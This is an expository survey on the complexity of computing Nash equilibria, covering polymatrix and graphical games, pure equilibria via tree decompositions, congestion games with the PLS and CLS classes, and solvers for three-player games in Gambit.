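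A different type of algorithm might do better on trees. Beyond trees, Elkind and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for graphs with constant pathwidth and at most three neighbours per player. Later work gives the constant as four. An early version of that work questioned part of the proof, but the current version cites the result without reservation.

The graphs in that proof contain loops. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) show that exact equilibria can be hard to find even without loops, in polymatrix games on trees with 20 actions per player and on a single path with 400. In earlier hardness proofs, each player simulates one gate of a circuit. Their proof uses a long, narrow circuit in which only a fixed number of values are in use at any step, so each player along the path can simulate a whole step. This requires more than two actions per player, so the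 result does not contradict the fast algorithm for two-action games on paths or settle the problem for two-action games on trees.

These hardness results are also consistent with the approximation schemes for trees. The schemes take time polynomial in 1/ε, so they are fast when ε is 1/n or 1/n², but not when ε is exponentially small, as it must be for the result to substitute for an exact equilibrium. In two-player games with n actions, by contrast, finding an equilibrium with an error of even 1/n is PPAD-complete. A tree structure with few actions therefore makes approximation much easier, although exact equilibria can remain hard to find.

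### When every pair plays a zero-sum game

Some polymatrix games are easy to solve on every graph, even one with many loops. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani report that Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved this for games in which every linked pair plays a zero-sum game. An equilibrium is then the solution of a linear program, as in a two-player zero-sum game.

Write xⱼ(c) for the probability that player j plays action c, and Aᵢⱼ(b, c) for player i's payoff from the game with j when they play b and c. Player i's expected payoff from action b is

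pᵢ(b) = Σⱼ Σ꜀ Aᵢⱼ(b, c) · xⱼ(c),

where j runs over i's neighbours. No two unknowns multiply each other, because each neighbour contributes separately. The program is to

minimise Σᵢ vᵢ, subject to vᵢ ≥ pᵢ(b) for every player i and action b,

with each player's probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1.

The constraints make vᵢ at least as large as player i's best-response payoff. Since every pair's payoffs cancel, the players' payoffs always add to zero. The sum of the vᵢ is therefore at least the sum of everyone's regrets, which is never negative. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, and setting each vᵢ to player i's payoff there makes the sum zero. So the minimum is zero, and in any solution that reaches it, every player's regret is zero. For 20 players with two actions each, the program has only 60 unknowns.

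If the pairs' payoffs do not cancel, this argument fails for the same reason as with two players.

### A fixed error, with many players

The sampling method makes it easier to find an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error when there are two players, but with many players it would have to try combinations of strategies for all of them. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in many-player games is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

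Comparison gadgets are unreliable near a boundary between two cells, so earlier constructions averaged the push over many points. Chen and colleagues needed more points as the number of dimensions grew, which forced the error to shrink. Rubinstein uses a function whose push is nearly the same in all the cells around a corner, where several boundaries meet. The circuit then has to avoid only one boundary at a time, so a constant number of points is enough.

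Rubinstein's ε is an unspecified, extremely small constant, so the result did not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of, say, 0.001. *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler starting point for hardness proofs, which shows that the problem remains hard even when much larger errors are allowed.

Pure-Circuit is a problem about a network of logic gates that may contain loops. Each node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a value that carries no information. One version has three types of gate:

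- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if at least one input is 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

In all other cases, the outputs can be anything. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. Without PURIFY, this would be trivial, because setting every node to ⊥ would work.

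For example, suppose a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate takes v as input and outputs u. If u were 0, v would be 0, and the NOT gate would make u equal to 1. Likewise, if u were 1, the NOT gate would make it 0. So u must be ⊥. Then v must be ⊥, since otherwise the NOT gate would make u either 0 or 1, and w must be 0 or 1. Finding values that satisfy every gate in a large network is PPAD-complete.

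### Where one half comes from

If each player has two actions, it is easy to find a 1/2-approximate equilibrium of any graphical game by letting everyone toss a fair coin. Each player then plays a best response at least half the time, so they get at least half of their best possible payoff, which is at most 1. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) prove in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do better in general.

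Their proof turns a Pure-Circuit network into a game in which a large group of players represents each node. For a NOT gate, every player in the output group gets 1 for doing the opposite of the majority of the input group, and 0 otherwise. If ε is 0.4 and the input group has a clear majority, an output player who chose the wrong action half the time would have a regret of about 0.5, which exceeds ε. So each output player must favour the right action, if only slightly, and in a large group the majority is then almost certain to be right. The next gate therefore also receives a clear signal. If a regret of 1/2 were allowed, all the players could toss coins, and the output would no longer depend on the input.

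For PURIFY, each output group responds to whether the share of the input group that plays 1 is above a cut-off, which is slightly below half for one output group and slightly above half for the other. The expected share cannot be close to both cut-offs, so at least one output group receives a clear signal.

For ε = 0.4, the proof uses a group of more than 8,600 players for each node, and a player in an AND gate's output group has twice that many neighbours. The group size does not grow with the network, so the reduction still takes polynomial time, but even one such player's payoff table would be too large to write out. The threshold of 1/2 therefore applies to games in which players have a large constant number of neighbours. It does not imply that games with two or three neighbours per player are hard at an error of 0.4.

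In a well-supported equilibrium, every action a player uses must be within ε of the best. If at most d neighbours affect each player, finding such an equilibrium is easy for ε ≥ 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1) and PPAD-complete for smaller ε. The algorithm finds players who have an action within ε of the best whatever their neighbours do, fixes that action, simplifies the game, and repeats. The remaining players each toss a coin to choose an action. The threshold is 0.6 with two neighbours and about 0.78 with three, so the best guarantees we can expect are weak.

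### One sixth, and what it implies for games

Hardness proofs for many other problems start from generalized circuits, the networks of arithmetic and logic gates that Chen and colleagues introduced. These proofs give stronger results if the circuits stay hard at larger errors. Work on Pure-Circuit had shown that they are hard for errors below 0.1, while the only known algorithm, which sets every value to 1/2, worked only for errors of at least 1/2. In October 2026, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos) showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and can be solved in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

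For errors below 1/6, they build a PURIFY gate from twelve gates of a generalized circuit. At 1/6, their algorithm starts with every value unresolved and uses the gates to settle the values gradually. Subtraction makes this difficult because its output may have to fall and later rise again as more becomes known about its inputs, so simple updates could go on forever. The algorithm therefore tracks how much is known about each value separately from the number assigned to it. It uses seven states of knowledge, which correspond to only four numbers: 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Each update adds knowledge, and no value can change state more than three times, so the process soon stops.

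Because of the algorithm, a hardness proof that starts from generalized circuits cannot assume they are hard at an error of 1/6 or more, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. A stronger result has to start from another problem, such as Pure-Circuit, or use special features of the game.

The same way of updating values also gives better algorithms for games. In two-action polymatrix games, it finds a 0.191-approximate equilibrium, where the previous best was 0.2. The guarantee carries over to two-player games in which the players have private information and two actions for each thing they might know. These are the current limits for games with two actions:

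| | PPAD-complete below | Polynomial time from |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical games, approximate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Graphical games, well-supported | 1 | 1 |
| Polymatrix games, approximate | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Polymatrix games, well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the number of neighbours can be any constant, and every profile has an error of at most 1. Only the third row still has a gap. With more than two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds equilibria of polymatrix games with an error just above 1/2, but as of 2022 nobody knew of one with that guarantee for graphical games in general.

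The regret can be much smaller in more specific games. In one model of public goods, each player decides whether to buy a good at a price of 1/2, and benefits fully if they or any neighbour who affects them buys it. If at most two others affect each player, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos reduce the regret from 1/4 to about 0.058.

They also consider leaving some players dissatisfied. Suppose at most two others affect each player, and the number of actions is bounded. In a polymatrix game, their algorithm finds a profile in which all but at most about a quarter of the players have no regret. It sets aside up to that many players, chosen so that the influences among the rest form loops only within small groups. It gives the players set aside arbitrary strategies, then solves the groups one at a time, starting with those that no other group affects. For graphical games, the same method makes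 the satisfied players' regret as small as we like. For sparse games in general, the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the fraction of satisfied players arbitrarily close to 1, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

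## When is an equilibrium without randomisation easy to find?

A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) mention criticism of randomised strategies among game theorists as one reason to look for pure ones. But some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium, so we first have to decide whether one exists.

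A pure equilibrium, one without randomisation, is easy to find when we have the full payoff table. We check each cell to see whether any player could gain by switching, as we did with the 3-by-2 game, where only the cell for row 1 and left passed the test. For 20 players with two actions each, this takes about 21 million comparisons, which a computer does in under a second. The scan finds every pure equilibrium, as Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) point out in *Pure Nash Equilibria*. The problem becomes hard only when the game has a short description but far too many cells to scan.

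### A circuit that ends in matching pennies

Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if each player has three actions and at most three neighbours. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) proved the same for two actions.

Their proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit of logic gates output "true". The game has one player for each input and each gate, and each of them chooses true or false. Input players get 1 whatever they do. A gate player gets 1 for choosing the gate's correct output, given the choices of the players feeding into it, and 0 otherwise. Two more players have payoffs that depend on the output gate's player. If that player chooses true, both get 1 whatever they do. If that player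 chooses false, the two play matching pennies against each other.

In a pure equilibrium, every gate player must play the correct value for its gate, so the output player's choice is the circuit's real output. If some inputs make that output true, every player can get a payoff of 1, and nobody gains by switching. If no inputs do, one of the last two players always gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and those of at most two others, and with an extra gate that copies the output, no player has more than three neighbours.

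The problem stays NP-complete even if players are allowed any regret below 1, because all payoffs in this game are 0 or 1 and a player who is not at a best response could therefore gain a full point.

The problem is just as hard for some other games with short descriptions. *Games on Graphs* (Thomas, 2011) lists NP-completeness results for anonymous games, in which players care only about how many others chose each action, and for games in which a circuit computes the payoffs. The problem is probably harder if groups of players can also switch together. Gottlob and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given pure equilibrium survives every joint deviation is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

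### From a game to a constraint problem

Pure equilibria are easy to find when the graph of the game is close to a tree. The method first turns the game into a constraint problem, where the task is to find values for variables that satisfy a list of rules. Each player has one variable, whose value is the player's action, and one constraint, which lists the combinations of actions in the neighbourhood at which that player has no reason to switch. The solutions are exactly the pure equilibria.

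Gottlob and colleagues give an example with five friends who each choose between a film and an opera. Their payoffs amount to these constraints:

| Player | Players in the constraint | What the constraint requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pauline | Pauline, Frank | Pauline goes where Frank goes |
| Robert | Robert, Frank | Robert goes where Frank does not |
| Mary | Mary, Robert | Mary goes where Robert goes |
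| Frank | Frank, Pauline, Robert | if Pauline and Robert agree, Frank joins them |
| George | George, Frank, Pauline | nothing |

George wants Frank and Pauline to be together, but George's own choice has no effect on that, so any choice is a best response.

Next, we draw a graph that joins two players whenever they appear in the same constraint. This graph has more links than the graph of the game. For example, it joins Pauline and Robert, who don't affect each other's payoffs, because Frank's constraint contains both. We then arrange the players in overlapping groups, as in the definition of treewidth, so that every constraint fits inside a group. Here three groups in a line are enough: Mary and Robert; Robert, Frank and Pauline; and Frank, Pauline and George.

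The algorithm moves along the line. For each choice by the players that two groups share, it counts the ways the earlier players can satisfy their constraints.

1. For each choice by Robert, exactly one choice by Mary works. Both of Robert's choices therefore get a count of 1.
2. Of the eight combinations for Robert, Frank and Pauline, only two satisfy all three of their constraints. Either Frank and Pauline see the film while Robert goes to the opera, or the reverse. Each has a count of 1.
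3. In both cases George can choose either, so there are four pure equilibria.

If the groups form a tree, the algorithm starts from the ends and multiplies the counts wherever branches meet. To list the equilibria, it goes back through the tables and fills in the choices. Each table has at most one entry per combination of actions in a group, so for n players with α actions each and groups of at most w + 1 players, the work grows like n · αʷ⁺¹. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* (Daskalakis, 2018) shows that the tables compactly describe all pure equilibria, even when there are exponentially many. Listing them takes time polynomial in the length of the list. If the numbers of actions and neighbours are bounded, the method is fast even when the treewidth grows like the logarithm of the number of players.

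Daskalakis obtains these results by giving each profile a weight, which is the product of a factor of 1 for every player at a best response and a small number ε for every other player. A profile in which three players are not at a best response has weight ε³, and only a pure equilibrium has weight 1. Finding a pure equilibrium then becomes a standard problem in statistics, so on graphs with many loops one can also try random sampling methods that favour heavier profiles, though these are not guaranteed to succeed.

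Unlike the tree algorithm for mixed equilibria, this algorithm gives exact answers and needs no grid of probabilities. On graphs of bounded pathwidth, pure equilibria can be found in polynomial time, even though finding an exact mixed equilibrium can be PPAD-complete. On general graphs, pure equilibria are harder to find than mixed ones, unless NP = coNP.

The payoffs have to be given as tables. Gottlob and colleagues show that if a short program computes them instead, the problem is NP-complete even on trees. A central player can then evaluate a long formula whose variables are the other players' actions and, if the formula is false, play a version of matching pennies with one more player.

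Bounded treewidth is almost the only property of the graph that makes the problem easy. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, repeatedly remove players whose actions affect nobody else, since these players can always choose a best response once the others have settled. If only a bounded number of players affect each payoff, then under reasonable complexity assumptions the problem is easy for a family of graphs exactly when the graphs that remain after these removals have bounded treewidth.

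### The cost of width, and a mistaken algorithm

The groups must form a tree decomposition of the constraint graph, whose treewidth can be larger than that of the game's graph. The usual solution is to start with a tree decomposition of the game's graph and add to each group all the neighbours of its players. If each player has at most α actions and Δ neighbours, and the game's graph has treewidth w, the running time is about α^((Δ+1)w) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the game's description. With two actions, three neighbours and treewidth 4, the exponential factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

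In 2015 Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen published an algorithm that seemed to remove Δ from the exponent, which would reduce this factor to about 2⁴. In July 2026 Michael Lampis and Yiren Lu showed in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* that the algorithm is wrong. For each player, it stores the player's action and best response to the neighbours processed so far, rather than the neighbours' actions. But the best response also depends on neighbours the algorithm has not yet processed.

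A game with four players shows the error. Players 1 and 4 are always content. If they choose the same action, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2. If they choose different actions, player 2 wants to differ and player 3 wants to match. Either player 2 or player 3 is therefore always dissatisfied, so there is no pure equilibrium. The algorithm finishes with player 1 before it reaches player 4, when any choices by players 2 and 3 could still be best responses. It therefore records no restriction on those choices and later reports an equilibrium.

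Lampis and Lu also show that no repair is likely to achieve the claimed speed. They start with the problem of choosing one point from each of k groups of n points so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. For each group, about log₂ n players with two actions each encode the chosen point in binary. For each pair of groups, one player checks that the two chosen points are linked, and two others play matching pennies if they are not. With 5 groups of 1,000 points, the game has 50 players for the groups and 30 for the pairs. Every link in the game's graph involves at least one of those 30, so the treewidth is at most 30, however many points the groups contain.

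An algorithm of the claimed kind would therefore solve the linked-points problem in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c does not grow with k. Researchers believe that this is impossible, a belief written as FPT ≠ W[1]. This belief used to follow from ETH, but ETH has been refuted, which removes that support without disproving the belief. The argument does not rule out the older algorithm, because the checking players have more than 2 log₂ n neighbours, so that algorithm's running time includes n raised to a power that grows with k.

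Lampis and Lu improve the older algorithm by adding fewer neighbours to each group. If the groups form a line, then at any point along it, either at most half of a player's neighbours have already appeared or at most half are still to come. The algorithm can add just the smaller set, as long as it also inserts one larger group where the smaller set changes, so that some group contains the player's whole constraint. With three neighbours, each player now adds one neighbour instead of three. If the groups form a tree, three branches can meet at a group, each containing a third of the player's neighbours, and the algorithm then has to keep two thirds of them.

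| Method | Exponent of α | Two actions, three neighbours, width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm, treewidth w | (Δ + 1)w | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |
| New algorithm, treewidth w | ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋w | 2¹² = 4,096 |
| New algorithm, pathwidth p | ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋p | 2⁸ = 256 |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The last row applies only if the pathwidth is also 4.

When Δ is odd and at least 3, the pathwidth bound is probably the best possible. Lampis and Lu prove that lowering α in the bound by any amount is equivalent to refuting pw-SETH, the hypothesis that no algorithm running in time (2 − δ)ᵖ times a polynomial, for any δ > 0, can decide whether a logical formula of pathwidth p has a solution. The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 do not directly refute pw-SETH, because their running time depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the pathwidth. The best exponent is still unknown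 for even Δ and for treewidth. Lampis and Lu suspect that this problem, unlike most, may not be equally hard for pathwidth and treewidth.

### When selfish steps must end

Some games have payoffs that guarantee a pure equilibrium, whatever their graph. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and tries to minimise their own total delay. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a pure equilibrium.

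Suppose four drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes per car on it, so two cars take 20 minutes each. Road B takes 12 minutes per car. All four drivers start on A and switch roads one at a time, whenever switching shortens their own trip.

| Cars on A and B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 40 | – | 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 |
| 3 and 1 | 30 | 12 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 12 = 72 |
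| 2 and 2 | 20 | 24 | 10 + 20 + 12 + 24 = 66 |

Having two cars on A and two on B is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched from A to B would take 36 minutes instead of 20, and one who switched from B to A would take 30 instead of 24.

Rosenthal's potential adds up, for each road, the delay with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the current number:

φ = Σₑ [dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(nₑ)],

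where nₑ is the number of players on road e and dₑ(k) is its delay with k players. A driver who leaves a road removes the last term of its sum, which is exactly the delay that driver had there. Joining a road adds a term equal to the driver's new delay. So φ falls by exactly what the driver saves, 28 minutes in the first switch and 6 in the second. There are finitely many combinations of routes and φ falls at every step, so the steps can't go round in a circle as they do in matching pennies. They must end, and they can end only at a pure equilibrium. The potential is not the total travel time, which here falls by 58 minutes and then by 14.

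### Why the steps can take so long

The argument doesn't limit the number of steps, because there can be exponentially many combinations of routes and the potential may fall by only a tiny amount with each step.

The class PLS, short for "polynomial local search", covers problems of this kind. Each solution has a score and a set of neighbouring solutions, and a fast procedure finds a lower-scoring neighbour if there is one. The task is to find a solution with no lower-scoring neighbour. In one of the hardest problems in PLS, certain trios of people each carry a penalty that applies if all three are on the same team, and the task is to split everyone into two teams so that no single person can reduce the total penalty by switching.

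Fabrikant and colleagues turn this into a congestion game. Each trio has two resources, one per team, with no delay for up to two users and a delay equal to the penalty for three. Each person chooses a team and uses that team's resource for every trio they belong to. The potential is the total penalty, and the pure equilibria are exactly the splits that no single person can improve by switching teams. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is therefore PLS-complete. A much longer proof extends this to road networks in which players have different starting points and destinations.

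These games also have starting positions from which every sequence of improving steps to an equilibrium is exponentially long, even if we choose who moves next. Finding an equilibrium that the players could reach by such steps from a given start is PSPACE-complete, as is finding the end of a Lemke–Howson path.

Small regret is much easier to achieve. If we scale the delays so that each player's total lies between 0 and 1, the potential with n players is at most n, because it counts each player's delay as if some of the others had not yet joined. If players switch only when they gain more than ε, they stop after at most n/ε steps. For 100 players and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps. The argument fails if regret has to be small compared with each player's own delay, which may be tiny.

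If all players share a starting point and a destination, standard algorithms can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel lanes that hold one car each and have delays dₑ(1), dₑ(2), …, dₑ(n). Sending n cars through this network with the smallest total delay minimises the potential. In the example with two roads, the four smallest lane delays are 10, 12, 20 and 24, so two cars take each road and the potential is 66.

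Small changes to the rules can make an equilibrium harder to find. In *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games*, Ackermann and Skopalik consider drivers who are not allowed on some roads, such as truck drivers who must avoid narrow ones. Finding an equilibrium is then PLS-complete with only three players, although it takes polynomial time if the number of roads is fixed.

If some players send more traffic than others, there may be no pure equilibrium, and *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But for linear delays, Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues, in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*, cite a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium to within a constant factor.

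### Mixed equilibria of congestion games

A pure equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, mixed or pure, is no harder than finding a pure one. The problem is therefore in PLS. It is also in PPAD, like other equilibrium problems. It is unlikely to be complete for either class, because then one class would contain the other, which researchers believe is false.

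In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined a class for such problems, called CLS, for "continuous local search". A typical CLS problem is to move through a continuous space in steps that lower a continuous function, until the steps have almost no effect. They conjectured that CLS was smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS, the set of problems in both PPAD and PLS. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues proved that the two classes are equal.

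Gradient descent searches for a low point of a function f by repeatedly moving from the current point x to x − η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) points in the steepest uphill direction and η sets the step size. If a step leaves the permitted region, the method moves to the nearest point inside. The search is in PPAD because a point where the method stops is a fixed point of a continuous function, and in PLS because it makes progress by lowering f. Fearnley and colleagues showed that finding such a point is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS even when the region is a square. Their result relies on requiring an exponentially small error. With an error of 1/n or 1/n², gradient descent finishes in polynomial time.

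A fast algorithm for CLS would be surprising, because given one instance of a PPAD-complete problem and one of a PLS-complete problem, it would always solve at least one of them, though we could not choose which. Cryptography also provides evidence that CLS is hard, as it does for PPAD, if we assume that programs can be securely scrambled.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for this class. In the basic version of their construction, one team chooses a point x in a square and another chooses a point y. Everyone gets the same payoff,

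−‖x − y‖² + ε · φ(x),

where φ is the function whose stopping points we want and ε is small. The first term rewards the teams for staying close together, so even if they randomise, they do so within a tiny area. If φ rises in some direction there, a small move that way gains more than it loses, so an equilibrium has to be near a stopping point.

A player cannot have exponentially many actions, so the full construction has one player for each binary digit of a coordinate. Moving from 0111 to the next number, 1000, would then require four players to switch at once, but a single player can change only one digit. Babichenko and Rubinstein add a player who can override the last digits, so that one switch is enough.

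Their games rely on interactions among five players at a time and do not fit into a road network, so the road-network case remained open. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete on road networks, even when every delay is proportional to the number of cars. The same holds for network coordination games, which are polymatrix games where the two players in each linked pair always get the same payoff. By contrast, polymatrix games where each pair's payoffs cancel are easy.

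The proof starts from the problem of finding a stopping point for a quadratic function on a cube. Payoffs from pairs of players can produce products of two different players' probabilities but never squares, so the construction gives each variable z two copies, x and y, and replaces z² with xy. The construction must then make the copies agree. Also, a coordination game always has a pure equilibrium, even when the quadratic function has no stopping point at a corner of the cube. The construction adds control players to handle both problems. If at least one control player randomises, the two copies agree and give a stopping point. If none does, the control players' choices encode a point on a fine grid where no small step lowers the function, and that point leads to a stopping point.

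Babichenko and Rubinstein see the hardness of finding mixed equilibria as a further reason to measure the inefficiency of selfish routing at correlated equilibria, which drivers can find.

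## How are games with many players solved when the interactions form no simple graph?

The fast methods for trees and for congestion games rely on special structure. In many games, every player can affect every other, or the graph of who affects whom has many loops. Most general solvers for such games trace a path to an equilibrium. None is fast on every game, but structure can greatly reduce the computation needed for each step.

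### Why a third player makes a difference

In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know the supports, but with three players they contain products of probabilities. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) demonstrates the solvers in the software package Gambit on a three-player game from McKelvey and McLennan. Each player has two actions, and the cells list the players' payoffs in order.

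| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays 1 | Player 3 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9, 8, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 9, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play action 1. If all three randomise, each must be indifferent between their two actions:

- player 1 is indifferent if (2b − 1)(4c − 1) = 0;
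- player 2 is indifferent if (2a − 1)(3c − 1) = 0;
- player 3 is indifferent if 13ab − 4a − 4b + 1 = 0.

The first equation requires b = 1/2 or c = 1/4, and the second requires a = 1/2 or c = 1/3. Setting a and b both to 1/2 violates the third equation, and c cannot be both 1/4 and 1/3. That leaves two solutions: a = 2/5, b = 1/2, c = 1/3 and a = 1/2, b = 2/5, c = 1/4. Both are equilibria with the same supports. In a two-player game without coincidental ties, a pair of supports has at most one equilibrium.

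These equations are unusually easy to solve because two of them factor. With n players, the equations can contain products of n − 1 probabilities.

The equilibria can also form a curve. In another of Turocy's three-player games, the equilibria in which everyone randomises are the profiles with c = 1/4 and 2ab = 3(1 − a)(1 − b). A list of corners, which is enough to describe any set of equilibria in a two-player game, cannot describe this curve. The continuation solver described below failed on this game because its numerical error grew too large.

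### Finding every equilibrium

*Software for Solving Noncooperative Strategic Form Games* (Turocy, 2010) describes a general method for finding all equilibria of a game with more than two players, provided there are no coincidental ties. The method extends support enumeration by solving polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

A player with k actions has 2ᵏ − 1 possible supports, so the example has 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 combinations. Quick tests ruled out all but 11 of them. Gambit found seven equilibria. It made no progress on the last combination, in which everyone randomises, and Turocy stopped the run. The current version of Gambit solves the equations differently, by dividing the space of strategies into smaller and smaller cells until each contains exactly one equilibrium or none.

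A game with three players and 10 actions each already has about a billion combinations of supports. Each combination is a separate problem, so many computers can share the work, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

Simplicial subdivision finds an approximate equilibrium using the walk through rooms and doors from Sperner's lemma, then repeatedly restarts the walk near the latest approximation with a finer grid. The method can reach any desired accuracy, but the walk may take exponentially many steps. Turocy ran it on the example from six starting points, and each time it found the equilibrium in which everyone plays action 1.

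The continuation method of Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson, also called the global Newton method, starts from a game whose solution is obvious. It gives each player a random bonus for each action and multiplies all the bonuses by a number λ. If λ is large enough, the bonuses outweigh the payoffs, and the only equilibrium is for each player to choose the action with the largest bonus. The method then gradually removes the bonuses, adjusting the strategies to keep them in equilibrium. When λ reaches zero, the strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

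Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, explain the adjustment with a test for equilibrium. Let V(s) list the expected payoff of every action when the others follow the profile s, and let R replace any list of numbers with the nearest valid mixed strategies. Then s is an equilibrium exactly when

s = R(s + V(s)).

Suppose a player uses three actions with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the actions pay 4, 4 and 3. Adding the payoffs to the probabilities gives (4.5, 4.5, 3), and the nearest mixed strategy to that point is again (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the third action paid 5, the result would be (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), which differs from the original strategy, so the player would not be at a best response.

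With bonuses b, the equilibria correspond to the solutions of

w − R(w) − V(R(w)) − λb = 0,

where R(w) is the strategy profile. At each step, the method solves linear equations to find small changes in w and λ that keep the left-hand side at zero. The coefficients depend on how each action's expected payoff responds to changes in the other players' probabilities.

The path can turn back, so λ sometimes has to rise before falling again. In Turocy's run, the largest bonuses were for action 1 for player 1 and action 2 for the others. This profile is also an equilibrium without bonuses, so the solver recorded it when λ first reached zero. The solver then continued to negative values of λ, where the bonuses become penalties. Player 1 began to randomise, then player 2, then player 3, and λ returned to zero at a = 1/2, b = 2/5, c = 1/4. The path crossed zero seven times in total, each time at a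 different equilibrium.

For almost every choice of bonuses, the exact path reaches at least one equilibrium. A complete path passes through an odd number of them, because it runs from large positive to large negative values of λ. In two-player games the path consists of straight pieces, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm is the special case with a single bonus. With more players the path curves, so a solver that takes short straight steps drifts away from it. The solver can correct the strategies or change the bonuses to fit the current strategies, but changing the bonuses invalidates the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

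Another solver varies how accurately the players respond to their payoffs. In a logit equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to λ times that action's expected payoff, where λ now measures accuracy. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows the choices approach best responses. The solver starts at λ = 0 and follows the equilibria as λ increases.

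In the example, players 1 and 2 are each indifferent when the other plays both actions with equal probability, so both keep playing each action with probability 1/2. Player 3 then gets 3.5 from action 1 and 3 from action 2, and plays action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ/2)). This probability is 0.73 at λ = 2 and above 0.99 at λ = 10. As λ goes to infinity, player 3's strategy approaches always playing action 1, and the limiting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

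Two other methods are less dependable. Iterated polymatrix approximation replaces the game near the current profile with a polymatrix game, solves that game with a version of Lemke–Howson, and repeats from the solution. It is often quick but may never converge. Gambit also offers the search described in the first section, which tries to reduce all gains from deviating to zero. It can stall at a local minimum where some gains remain, so it may not find an equilibrium.

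Turocy's runs show how much the results depend on the method. The game has nine equilibria, the maximum number of isolated equilibria possible in a game of this size.

| Probabilities a, b, c | Methods that found it |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | polynomial equations, simplicial subdivision, polymatrix approximation |
| 1, 0, 0 | polynomial equations, continuation |
| 0, 1, 0 | polynomial equations, continuation |
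| 0, 0, 1 | polynomial equations, continuation |
| 0, 1/4, 1/3 | polynomial equations, continuation |
| 1/3, 1, 1/4 | polynomial equations, continuation |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1 | polynomial equations, logit |
| 1/2, 2/5, 1/4 | continuation |
| 2/5, 1/2, 1/3 | continuation |

In 2016 Turocy considered the logit solver the most reliable way to find one equilibrium in games with three or more players, but attributed this to the time spent programming it rather than to any theorem. In an earlier guide, Turocy suggested running several of the path-following methods to check whether an equilibrium is unique. If two methods return different equilibria, it is not unique, but there may be other equilibria even if all the methods agree.

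### The cost of each step

The path-following solvers spend much of their time computing expected payoffs. The continuation method also needs the derivatives of these payoffs, which are themselves expected payoffs. The derivative for action b of player i and action c of player j is i's expected payoff when i plays b, j plays c and everyone else follows their mixed strategy.

In a game with 20 players and two actions each, computing each derivative from a full payoff table requires a sum over 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of the other 18 players' actions. There are 1,520 derivatives, so each step along the path requires summing about 400 million terms.

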